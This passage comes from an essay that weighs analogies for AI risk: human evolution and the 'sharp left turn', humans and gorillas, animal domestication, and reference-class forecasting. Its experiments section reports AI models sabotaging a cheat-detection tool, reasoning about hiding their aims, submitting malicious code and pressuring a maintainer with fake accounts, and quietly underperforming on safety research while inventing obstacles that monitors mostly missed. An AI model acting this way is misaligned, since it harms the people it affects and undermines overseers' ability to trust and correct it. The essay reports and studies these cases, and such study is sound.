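Soares emphasises that when humans became clever enough to reason about fitness, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes. He expects a *sharp left turn* in AI, a point at which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour does not. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he used the example of Oreos and Doritos. A taste for sugar and fat kept our ancestors healthy, but the small gap between that taste and good nutrition became a large one when people learned to manufacture snacks. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives a possible counterpart in AI. If developers reward a system when people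 express approval, it might drug people to make them express happiness once it has more power.

Two explanations of the human case might also apply to AI. One is that selection acts on what organisms do, not on why they do it. An ape that eats because it is hungry leaves as many descendants as one that eats in order to have descendants, so selection favors neither. The other comes from Yudkowsky, who thinks feedback from the world corrects false beliefs much more reliably than wrong goals. Someone who is mistaken about which berries are poisonous will find out, but nothing will correct an odd goal that happens to produce the right conduct. Abilities should therefore carry over to new surroundings better than goals do.

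### What one species can establish

Human evolution shows that a search can select strictly for one thing and produce creatures that want another. People use contraception even though evolution selected for reproductive success, which is evidence against the claim that a system must want whatever its training selected for. Most critics of the analogy accept this much. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse*, rejects much of the analogy but accepts evolution as proof that such a mismatch can happen.

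Yudkowsky and Soares go further and predict that it *will* happen if developers continue as they are. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training on a simple, exact score doesn't produce a mind that pursues the score, and that this "is what happened in the only case we know about". We can't tell from one case how often something happens, and this case is less informative than it looks.

Quintin Pope, the alignment researcher who criticised Yudkowsky's rocket comparisons, argues in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) that evolution had almost no chance of making people want fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Selection can favour a trait only if individuals differ in it, and people who couldn't think of fitness couldn't differ in how much they wanted it. By contrast, a child soon learns what a lollipop is, and so can come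 to want one.

Suppose we want to know whether training usually produces the wrong goals even in a system that understands the right ones. Our ancestors didn't understand fitness, so humans were nearly certain to end up not wanting it either way. With invented numbers, the probability of that outcome might be 99% if the answer is yes and 98% if it is no. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, so someone who began at 50% should move to about 50.3%.

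Soares could answer that many people do understand fitness now, and still don't want it. Byrnes points out that if people wanted to spread their genes as widely as possible, they would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. This is better evidence, but it shows that creatures who already have goals don't drop them on learning what produced them. A language model gets its information in a different order, reading an enormous amount about honesty, kindness and what people want before developers reward it for anything. That makes it possible, though not certain, that training will attach the system's goals to the right ideas, which evolution could not do.

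In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a character called Simplicia makes a blunter objection. She says experience flatly contradicts the idea that you can't train for something and get it, since people train networks for very specific tasks all the time. She is right about what networks do, but the argument concerns what a system will do when its surroundings no longer resemble its training. Both sides would expect a long record of success in familiar surroundings. Our ancestors also did what selection favoured for a very long time.

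### Was fitness ever the target?

The researcher Kaj Sotala disputes the premise that fitness was the goal of selection. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and was never a target that humans could have missed. Selection favoured a collection of traits, including a taste for sweetness and an interest in sex, and people still have them. On this account, humans have turned out much as selection "designed" them, and evolution might even be weak evidence that goals instilled by training last.

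This seems right as biology, and it is a useful warning against talking as though evolution had intentions. But AI developers do have intentions, so we can explore how their plans might go wrong by asking what would have happened if somebody had wanted humans to pursue fitness and had given them the drives that evolution produced. Byrnes imagines a minor goddess called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to pass on as many genes as possible. She gives them a brain that learns, pain to keep them from injury, and a sweet tooth to make them eat fruit. She tests a few groups in Africa, finds that they do well, and leaves.

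When she returns in 2025, people are eating ice cream, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games, and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. The drives still work, but she never managed to make humans want fitness itself, and this has mattered more as they have become better at changing their surroundings. Byrnes leaves open whether she would be pleased or horrified, since she is imaginary and he could give her a purpose that fits either reaction. He thinks it is enough that she would be surprised, because developers might be surprised in the same way.

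### The trouble with sucralose

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use sucralose, an artificial sweetener, to show how far a trained preference can drift from what produced it. Selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, and so gave humans a taste for sugar. People later invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but provides no energy.

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by an anonymous social scientist, argues that the example supports the opposite conclusion. Selection favoured reproduction, and energy mattered only as a means to it. In a country with plenty of food, a sweet tooth makes people obese, which is bad for their health and fertility. Sucralose lets them enjoy sweetness without the sugar, so it may bring them closer to what selection favoured. The review adds that eating sweetener isn't causing anyone to starve or fail to have children.

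The reviewer wins this exchange. Contraception is a much better example of a want coming apart from fitness, since it satisfies the want and directly prevents the reproduction. Soares's Oreos are better too. But sucralose does illustrate something else, which the reviewer accepts: that nobody could have predicted it from first principles. Yudkowsky has said that an alien who studied our evolution might expect our favourite food to be bear fat with honey and salt, and would not think of ice cream. (Someone has since tried the bear fat, and reported that it was surprisingly good.)

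An AI's wants could be unpredictable without being dangerous. An alien might fail to foresee ice cream and still correctly predict that humans would like sweet, fatty food. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can't predict exactly what an AI will want. To conclude that what it wants will be disastrous for us, they need a further argument about how much of the range of possible wants is harmful and how hard a system would pursue them. The reviewer also doubts that a system would pursue its wants without limit. People rarely do, because their many wants conflict. For example, he could kill the mosquitoes in his garden without guilt, but he doesn't spray because he also likes fireflies.

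One answer is that a system with many wants would have a use for all the matter and energy it could get if even one of those wants could never be fully satisfied. This follows if getting more doesn't require the system to sacrifice anything it cares about. The reviewer's example of fireflies shows that it often does, although people's concern for fireflies may not extend to mosquitoes.

### Eight billion humans

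Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, denies that human desires have diverged from genetic fitness in any way that matters. Measured by how many copies of their genes exist, humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical great ape species, with about eight billion people to a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Cannell thinks Soares focuses on one component of the design, conscious desire, and ignores the result. In his view, an AI project that turned out as well for its developers as humans have for their genes would be a great success.

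Readers replied that selection increases a gene's share of the population, not its total number of copies. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 5% more surviving children than everyone else, but everyone has fewer children as the gene becomes more common. If the share of carriers is *p*, each non-carrier leaves 1 − 0.2*p* descendants, and each carrier leaves 1.05 × (1 − 0.2*p*). The gene therefore spreads until *p* = 1. By then each person leaves 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 descendants, and the population shrinks by 16% every generation. The gene's share is at its maximum while its number of copies is falling. Measured by share, people who could raise six children and choose to raise one are also doing badly, however many other people there are.

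Cannell answered that this measure gives absurd results, because a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten, and was present in all ten, would get a perfect score. He also thinks selection between groups and species works against such genes. His critics replied that selection within a species is far stronger, which is the usual view among biologists.

Evolution has no goal, so neither measure can be its real one. Which is the better comparison depends on what we want to know about AI. The choices people make are more relevant to whether a trained system will pursue its developers' purpose as well as it could, and they show a failure. If the question is whether the result will be a catastrophe by the developers' standards, the total is the better comparison, and so far it shows a success.

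"So far" matters here because birth rates have fallen. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children each, slightly above the 2.1 or so that keeps a population stable, and in most countries they have fewer than 2.1. Cannell notes that some form of contraception is at least 5,000 years old, but the pill dates only from 1960. One reader expects selection to correct the decline, since groups that want many children will make up more of each generation. This may well happen, but it takes many generations, and people may change themselves faster by other means. If they eventually replace their DNA with something more durable, or copy their minds into computers, their genes will have done very badly.

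Cannell also argues from history that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might have found the ruins of dinosaur cities, and we haven't. But there would also be no ruins if no earlier species had become intelligent enough to build a city, which is the simpler explanation. Their absence is therefore very little evidence of how often intelligent species fail.

### Evolution or a lifetime of learning?

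Pope mainly objects to the premise that training is a search like evolution. Natural selection shaped people's thoughts and wants only indirectly, by adjusting genes. Those genes set up a brain that can learn and the circuits that reward it, and each person then learned what to want. The genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. It has about three billion letters, each holding two bits, and the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so even a genome that only described the brain would have just one bit for about every 17,000 connections. Training, by contrast, adjusts every weight in a network directly, as experience adjusts the connections in a brain.

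So there are two ways to line up humans with AI:

| In AI | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The training process | Natural selection over many generations | One person's learning from birth |
| What it adjusts | Genes | Connections in the brain |
| The score | Inclusive genetic fitness | Rewards such as pleasure and relief from pain |
| The trained system | The human species | An adult |
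| Number of examples | One | Billions |

Pope prefers the lifetime comparison partly because of the last row. People differ in their upbringing and in what they find rewarding, and psychologists can study them today, whereas nobody knows exactly what selection favored in the distant past. In 2022 he guessed that about 60% of our intuitions about how training shapes goals should come from human learning, about 4% from evolution, and the rest from sources such as economics and experiments on AI. He later shifted much of the weight to the experiments.

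In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argues that a modern person who likes ice cream is a new training run on new data. She grew up in the modern world, where she ate ice cream and her brain rewarded her for it. The argument from evolution instead treats her as a system that finished its training in prehistoric Africa and then moved to a world with ice cream. We should expect two training runs on different data to differ more than one system does in two places. In Pope's view, the example shows only one thing about a single training run, which is that rewarding a learner for something makes it do more of the same. He therefore thinks the remedy is to avoid rewarding AI systems for bad behavior, though he concedes that this isn't easy.

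The lifetime comparison is encouraging in some ways. Someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not use great power to wipe them out. But Pope says that people don't want the thing their learning rewards, either. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a member of their family, because they want their family and not the reward signal that taught them to love it. This is reassuring if developers reward the right things and the system comes to value those things, but less so if they only reward things that look right.

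Byrnes agrees with Pope that training resembles a lifetime of learning more than it resembles evolution. But developers also choose what the learning process rewards, as the goddess Ev does in Byrnes's example, and what they reward can differ from what they want. Evolution therefore remains relevant as an analogy for designing the training rather than for the training itself.

How much this matters depends partly on how much of what people want is specified by their genes rather than learned. When CuriousApe11 asked in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023) how similar the two processes are, Byrnes replied that evolution mostly designed a learning process. He added that Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and others think learning within a lifetime is less important, and that Yudkowsky and Soares are probably closer to that view. If genes specify much of what people want, evolution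 shaped minds more directly than Pope allows, and the original analogy is stronger.

Pope then argues that once we understand why humans turned out as they did, and see that the reason doesn't apply to AI, we should stop citing evolution altogether. He gives the example of a car company run by "insane space clowns", whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. The only lesson for other car makers is not to use landmines. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases, since the exact mechanism hardly ever carries over.

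Pope's rule is sound, and it is much the same as the test for a critical disanalogy. An argument from analogy fails if the only cause of the original outcome is absent from the target. But it can be hard to show that a cause was the only one. Landmines fully explain the exploding cars. Our ancestors didn't want fitness partly because they didn't know about it, but also because selection favored behavior regardless of the motives behind it, and the same may be true of AI training.

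### Why human abilities took off

The sharp left turn also requires a sudden change of surroundings, and Pope thinks humans had one for a reason that AI lacks. He supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second. Over a generation of 20 years that makes

2 × 20 × 365 × 24 × 60 × 60 ≈ 1.26 billion adjustments,

while the genes change once. For most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learned disappeared when it died. If human culture saves even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it still moves about 100,000 times faster than evolution. Developers have no comparable reserve waiting to be released, because they already spend most of their computing on the learning itself.

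Byrnes thinks this account is incomplete, because passing on ideas is useful only if somebody can tell which ones make sense and build on them. For example, mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. He argued in January 2025 that released AI systems could do little of this, and that when they could, they would start to create new surroundings for themselves, as humans did. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a specialist in the problem credited the proof with a completely new construction. Mathematics is an easier case than business or politics because a computer can check a proof, but AI systems can now produce important knowledge that nobody gave them.

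### What developers can do that evolution could not

Developers can, at least to some extent, look inside an AI system, choose the experiences that shape it, and intervene when it behaves in unintended ways. Evolution had no way to do any of this with humans, so it could not intervene when people invented condoms. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* therefore proposes that training for a particular task is less like natural selection and more like breeding animals, since somebody decides what to reward.

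Breeding has a good record of producing the traits breeders want, but it also produces traits they didn't select for. A hen in a shared cage can lay more eggs by bullying the others, so choosing the best individual layers can favour aggression. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir instead selected whole groups of hens that lived together. Annual mortality among his birds fell from 68% in the second generation to about 9% in the fourth. The example gives some support to each side of the argument about AI risk. Selecting on a reasonable measure caused hidden harm, but a person who could see the harm changed the measure and largely removed it.

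Pope thinks developers would have to be reckless to repeat evolution's result for the same reasons. They would have to build a second learning process inside the first, with rewards that made no reference to human values, give it billions of times more computing than the process that shaped it, and then leave it alone. Since he wrote this in 2023, developers have begun letting systems reason at length and work unattended for a day or more, which is a step towards the third condition but nowhere near the other two.

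Byrnes considers supervision the most important difference, because Ev was away for 100,000 years. He is less hopeful about testing before release, because he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet still has no idea what humanity will do in the far future. A system that keeps discovering new options would be similarly hard to predict. He is mostly pessimistic even about supervision, since an AI that could run a company would be useful largely because nobody had to approve each of its ideas.

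Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the tools don't let developers set a system's goals directly. Developers can't insert a desire to be helpful, so they reward outward signs of it, such as approval from the people who rate the system's answers. This is true of present methods, but developers, unlike evolution, can search for situations in which helpfulness and approval conflict, and train on those. Experiments can begin to show whether they will find enough of these situations.

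### Experiments on trained systems

Yudkowsky was already slightly out of date when he called humans the only case we know about. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to play well but with the wrong goal, which is enough to establish the possibility claim without appealing to human evolution.

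Humans are the only example of a learner that became able to remake its whole surroundings. No experiment has reproduced this, and developers want to know what happens to a system's goals at that point, so the argument from evolution is worth taking seriously as a hypothesis. It is a weak basis for a forecast because it rests on a single case, with at least one cause that doesn't apply to AI. Evidence about probabilities has to come from studying what training does to real systems.

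The most relevant experiment of 2025 is in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program quit early with a signal that meant "all tests passed". When they then trained the model on real programming tasks that were open to these tricks and rewarded it for passing, it learned to cheat, as expected.

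At about the same point, the model began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on a safety project's code, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time by weakening a tool meant to detect cheating. When they asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its true aims in about half of its answers. Ordinary safety training, which used chat conversations, made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks by itself. This resembles the evolution argument fairly closely, since good conduct carried over only to situations like those in training.

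The researchers also found a remedy with no counterpart in evolution, since nobody could have explained to our ancestors what a sweet tooth was for. When they added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The reward and most of the rewarded conduct were the same in both versions, but the model had reason to interpret that conduct differently. So, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, a score doesn't fully determine what a system learns, but developers can influence the rest by other means.

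MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where they would work, so their figures don't show how often this happens in normal training. Misconduct in ordinary released models is better evidence of that. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, but when researchers asked it separately, it often described such an attack as harmful.

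Pope is right that AI systems, unlike our ancestors, can understand what their developers want. Claude Mythos 5 evidently did, but in this test that understanding did not control its behavior. Newer Claude models did attack less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a failure that was harder to see. According to its *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when they were described as capabilities research and about 10% when they were described as safety research, which is more than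 a third less. It didn't say that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a system for its results. Nobody had set out to reward poor safety work, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Yudkowsky and Soares would predict that much. But the drop coincided with ethical doubts on the model's part, and a conscientious person might also question many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases. A system that quietly does bad work because it has scruples is a serious problem for its developers, but it is not much like a creature with strange, inhuman desires.

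Collier similarly observed in 2025 that AI systems learn from human writing, and that when they have acted against people's interests, their motives have been easy to understand. Chatbots, for example, flatter their users because flattery keeps people talking. She also pointed out that hostile outbursts like those of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which tried to break up a journalist's marriage, had become extremely rare among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. Developers had noticed the problem and used training to remove most of it.

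By August 2026, AI systems could do some of this work themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes how Anthropic used AI agents as alignment researchers on small open models. The agents reduced all ten failures they worked on, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. This suggests that unintended behavior in AI systems is easier to remove than the human taste for sugar.

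However, the agents had a clear measure of each failure before they started, and they worked on models much weaker than the ones that worry people most. Until OpenAI's staff became suspicious of GPT-6 Astra, nobody had a measure of how much worse it worked on safety research, so no agent could have been told to reduce the gap.

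## Humans and other animals: what greater intelligence brings

A system with the wrong goals is dangerous only if it has enough power to act on them. The best-known argument that AI will have this power compares people with gorillas. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, calls it the *gorilla problem*. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible* that appears in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), Russell writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He doesn't want people to end up in the same position with machines.

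Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that our intelligence gives us power over other species, and that we will build systems more intelligent than we are. He concludes that we will have to find a way to keep power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve your objectives whatever others want or do.

People usually conclude from the comparison with gorillas that the more intelligent party gains control and that the weaker party then does badly. You could accept the first conclusion and reject the second if you thought a superintelligence would run the world and treat us well. The two outcomes also have different causes, since whatever gave humans power over gorillas doesn't explain why we cut down their forests.

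### Did intelligence give humans control?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds the argument suggestive but "far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. The same is true of most pairs of species. Crows, for example, are more intelligent than pigeons but don't control them. Human control also has limits. Mosquitoes still spread malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. If greater intelligence were enough for control, we would expect many species to control others, but only humans do.

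Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, thinks humans owe their success to *cumulative culture*, meaning knowledge that people pass on and add to over many generations. The example he gave Dwarkesh Patel in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* is bitter cassava, which contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste, but the remaining poison builds up in the body over years, so people who eat it are unlikely to work out what is making them ill. People in South America nevertheless developed a long process that makes it safe. Henrich suggests that families who processed it more thoroughly were healthier and had more children, and that their neighbours copied them without knowing why it worked. When cassava reached Africa without the full recipe, people ate it badly processed and fell ill.

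Intelligent people without such knowledge often do terribly. Robert Burke died in 1861 after crossing the Australian desert, in an area where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. Henrich adds that camels that escaped from a similar expedition did fine, because they can smell water a mile away. Carlsmith similarly thinks that a lone, uneducated human would fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

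Conflicts between groups of people are better evidence, because they let us separate the effects of culture from those of intelligence. The Inuit spread from northern Alaska to Greenland with dog sleds, whaling boats and bows, and eventually wiped out the Dorset people, who had no bows. Henrich thinks the Dorset had probably once had better technology, but lost it as their communities scattered and stopped communicating. He doesn't suggest that the Inuit were born any cleverer. Better tools and organisation alone gave one group complete control over another.

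Henrich's argument from Neanderthals is much weaker. Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who replaced them, and he suggests that they may have been better at processing information. But he also puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at only about 0.24, so brain size accounts for about 6% (0.24²) of the variation in IQ. We can therefore infer very little about a Neanderthal's intelligence from the size of its brain.

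Culture can't be the whole explanation either, because chimpanzees also learn from one another and haven't built anything like a whaling boat. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and simple computer learners make virtual artefacts. Human reasoning was important for innovation, but groups still made more complex artefacts than anyone could alone in the same time. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* cites evidence that culture starts to accumulate only when individuals are good enough at solving problems.

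Human intelligence most likely passed some threshold that let knowledge accumulate, and the accumulated knowledge then provided most of the power. This would explain Carlsmith's point about mice, since chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but below the threshold. Russell might not object. He told Carroll, in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, that in some sense our intelligence isn't really in the individual, because we inherit so much of it from our culture. But his first premise then needs amending to say that our power over gorillas came from intelligence together with a culture they could not share.

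### Which of these would AI have?

On Henrich's account, a brilliant machine with no culture would be like Burke in the desert. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because AI systems learn from an enormous record of human culture, and Russell expects general-purpose AI to have access to all the knowledge and skills of the human race.

A machine that has learned from humanity's accumulated knowledge has a large advantage over any one person, but a much smaller one over humanity, which still has that knowledge. People can also read and use what AI systems write, which gorillas can't do with human writing. For AI to have the kind of advantage over humanity that humanity has over gorillas, AI systems would have to accumulate knowledge that people could not understand, or could not use as quickly.

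*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) distinguishes having the products of cultural transmission from taking part in it, and finds that no deployed system took part as of early 2026. The distinction is already becoming harder to draw, because mathematicians now study and simplify proofs that AI systems discovered, and developers can train later systems on the results.

Experiments suggest that AI systems could do more of this among themselves. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025), small language models that shared verified strategies improved from round to round and narrowed the gap with much larger models. In the simulated societies of *TerraLingua* (2026), AI agents built institutions and reused each other's work under the right pressures, but under other conditions the societies collapsed or stopped developing. *GlossoGen* (2026) reports that strong models invented languages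 for talking to each other, many of which looked inscrutable at first, and that weaker models could learn a language they couldn't invent. A private language could shut people out of a machine culture, but if weaker models can learn it, people may be able to use those models as interpreters.

AI systems can also pass on knowledge by being copied, which humans cannot. A child takes about twenty years to learn what her society knows, while a copy of an AI system immediately has all the knowledge of the original. Patel suggested to Henrich that billions of such copies could form a collective brain far beyond ours. Henrich saw great potential in this, but worried that the copying might be too faithful, because many human innovations began as copying mistakes. Others came from chance meetings or from shocks such as wars and pandemics.

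A simple calculation supports him. Suppose each of 300 people has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If 300 identical copies try the same things, the chance is still 1%. For real copies, the chance would be somewhere between, because they can work on different parts of a problem and make different random choices.

Too much contact can also reduce variety, and a population in which everyone immediately adopts the best current solution may never find a better one. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, give the example of electric cars, which were over a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900. Ford's Model T then beat them on price and range, and they largely disappeared for a century, although they might have been the better technology in the long run.

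Developers could reduce this problem by running many different models and keeping some of them apart, as Henrich suggested. So his account doesn't refute the first conclusion, but it changes which evidence matters. We learn less from a model's score on an intelligence test than from whether AI systems are building on each other's discoveries and whether people are keeping up.

### What happens to the weaker party

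Transformer's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book objected that the two can't explain why humans keep monkeys around when eliminating them might serve our aims better. A reader replied that side effects of human activity endanger more than half of primate species. He wrote that humanity has not valued monkeys more than the lumber and farmland it can get by destroying their habitats.

According to *The Current Status of the World's Primates*, conservationists classed 319 of 491 primate species, or 65%, as threatened with extinction in July 2020. In Madagascar the share was 96%, and at least 17 species of large lemur had already disappeared after people settled there. By 2018 fewer than 30 Hainan gibbons were left, according to *Extant primates and development of primatology in China*.

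Gorillas, Russell's own example, have fared as badly as most. The Jane Goodall Institute's *Lost in the Mist* reports that the eastern gorilla lost 70% of its population in 20 years. The causes include hunting around mines and the loss and break-up of forests. Hunters do mean to kill gorillas, but hardly anyone wants the species gone. It is declining because people want meat, minerals and land.

One kind of eastern gorilla has done much better. Mountain gorillas in the Virungas increased from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016, because people guarded them, treated their injuries and brought in money from tourists. Their success also led to crowding, and National Geographic (2017) reports that clashes between groups had become six times as frequent in ten years. Still, gorillas of the same species, facing the same more intelligent neighbours, declined or recovered depending on whether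 people looked after them.

Other animals have prospered because we have a use for them, or because we can't get rid of them. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, but many of them live for about six weeks in crowded sheds, so their numbers are a poor measure of how well they are doing. People have unintentionally carried house mice to every continent except Antarctica. The mice eat what we drop, need little room and breed quickly. Gorillas need a lot of forest and, as WWF notes, usually have one baby at a time, which makes it hard for them to recover from losses. Humans are more like gorillas than mice in these respects, because we also breed slowly and need a lot of land.

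Animals don't always stay useful to people. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910 as cars replaced horses, and that the remaining horses survive because people like them or still have work for them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could not stay useful to a superintelligence, because it could find a more efficient use for our matter and energy, so our survival would depend on whether it cared about us.

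The decline in horse numbers is a weaker precedent for humans than it looks. Owners decided how many foals to breed, and they bred fewer when they had no work for horses. Nobody breeds people for their work, so our numbers would not fall just because machines had taken our jobs. They would fall if machines took our food, land or energy, and gorillas are a better precedent for that.

The survival of monkeys disproves the claim that a more intelligent species always wipes out a less intelligent one, but that is all Transformer's objection shows. Monkeys have survived partly because people haven't yet needed all of their forests, and industrial society is only about two centuries old. *Primates in peril* finds that 72% of primate species are in decline in Brazil, Madagascar, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which together have about two thirds of all primate species.

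These cases also show that a species does badly when a far more powerful one wants the resources it lives on and cares little about its welfare. So an AI could be dangerous without hating us, which is the most valuable lesson of the gorilla problem. But the comparison with gorillas can't show whether an AI *would* be indifferent to people. Humans evolved with no particular concern for gorillas, whereas developers are trying to give AI systems a concern for people, and how often they succeed will depend on training.

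### Is domestication a closer case?

Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, but people will control many aspects of how they build AI systems, and Carlsmith considers this difference the most important weakness in the argument. He adds that whether people's control will be good enough is a substantial further question. His own case for concern has six premises about incentives, training and power, and doesn't depend on the comparison with chimpanzees.

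Domestication is an example of one species shaping another. People turned wolves into dogs, including the golden retriever in Barnett's question. Domestication can happen quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing the tamest of each generation as parents. Within about six generations, some cubs whimpered for attention and licked people's hands.

This is real evidence that selection can change how an animal treats people, and not only how it looks or what it can do. It also answers Russell's remark that nature has few good examples of a weaker species with power over a stronger one. A horse is several times as strong as its rider, and horses have worked for people for thousands of years. But horses are stronger only in body. In every case of domestication, the breeders were more intelligent than the animals they bred:

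| Relationship | More intelligent party | Party whose traits the other selected |
|---|---|---|
| Gorillas and humans | Humans | Neither |
| Dogs and humans | Humans | Dogs |
| Humans and superintelligent AI | AI | AI |

Humans are more intelligent than gorillas, as the AI in these arguments would be more intelligent than humans, but gorillas did not breed humans. Humans did breed dogs, much as they select AI systems, but dogs are less intelligent than their breeders. No animal comparison matches AI in both respects, so which one is closer depends on whether selection still works when the selected party is more intelligent than the selector.

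This may not work as well with AI. A breeder who makes a mistake can put the animal behind a fence or stop breeding from it, and the animal can do little about either. Belyaev could also trust that a fox that approached him calmly was calm, because it didn't know he was choosing parents and couldn't act tame in order to be chosen. Some AI models, by contrast, can already detect when researchers are testing them.

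On the other hand, developers can make AI systems more capable gradually. Today's systems are still in some ways less capable than the people who train them, so for now breeding is a closer analogy than the relationship between humans and gorillas. Developers can also use trusted systems to help examine slightly more capable ones, an option breeders don't have with animals. If that keeps working as the systems improve, people may never be in the gorillas' position. But if the systems start to fool their examiners, selection will favour the ones that do it best.

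## Reference-class forecasting and how it compares with analogy in tests

The analogies with foxes, gorillas, rockets and aeroplanes all use cases that somebody picked. *Reference-class forecasting* instead counts the outcomes of a defined set of past cases, the *reference class*. Its supporters expect this to produce better forecasts than a few familiar examples would, and researchers have run some tests of whether it does.

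### A textbook that took eight years

According to *The outside view*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a curriculum and textbook on decision-making for Israeli high schools. He asked everyone to write down how long it would take to submit a draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert what had happened to similar teams at the same stage. The expert realised that about 40% of them had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years to finish. He rated this team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, and hardly anyone used the result.

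The expert already knew this record when, minutes earlier, he gave an estimate as short as everyone else's. He had made that estimate from the *inside view*, by thinking about this team and its plan. The record of similar teams gave him the *outside view*. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, argue that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

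Planners underestimate risk partly because each thing that could go wrong is unlikely. If thirty independent mishaps each have a 4% chance, a planner can reasonably dismiss every one and still face a 71% chance of at least one. The record of past projects includes the effects of such mishaps, even those nobody would have thought of.

The record also provides a range of outcomes rather than a single number. The team had about a 40% chance of never finishing and almost no chance of finishing within 30 months. If the successful teams' times were spread evenly between seven and ten years, half of all the teams would have finished within nine and a half years.

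The story illustrates the method well but is poor evidence that it works. People retell it because the outside view turned out to be right, and they would have had less reason to retell it if the team had finished in two years.

### From the class to a forecast

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky set out the method in 1979. Lovallo and Kahneman explained it again in 2003, in a passage that *The outside view* quotes, with the example of a studio predicting a film's ticket sales:

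1. **Choose a reference class.** The studio might use recent films of the same genre with similar actors and budgets. The class should be large enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for its members to be comparable with the new film.
2. **Find the distribution of outcomes.** Suppose these films sold $40 million of tickets on average, with 10% selling less than $2 million and 5% more than $120 million.
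3. **Place the present case in the distribution.** From what it knows of the new film, the studio guesses $95 million.
4. **Judge how well such guesses predict.** Ideally, the studio compares its past guesses with actual sales. Suppose the correlation is 0.6, where 0 means that the guesses are worthless and 1 means that they match perfectly.
5. **Move the guess towards the average.** The less reliable the guesses, the further it should move:

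forecast = average + correlation × (guess − average) = 40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40) = $73 million.

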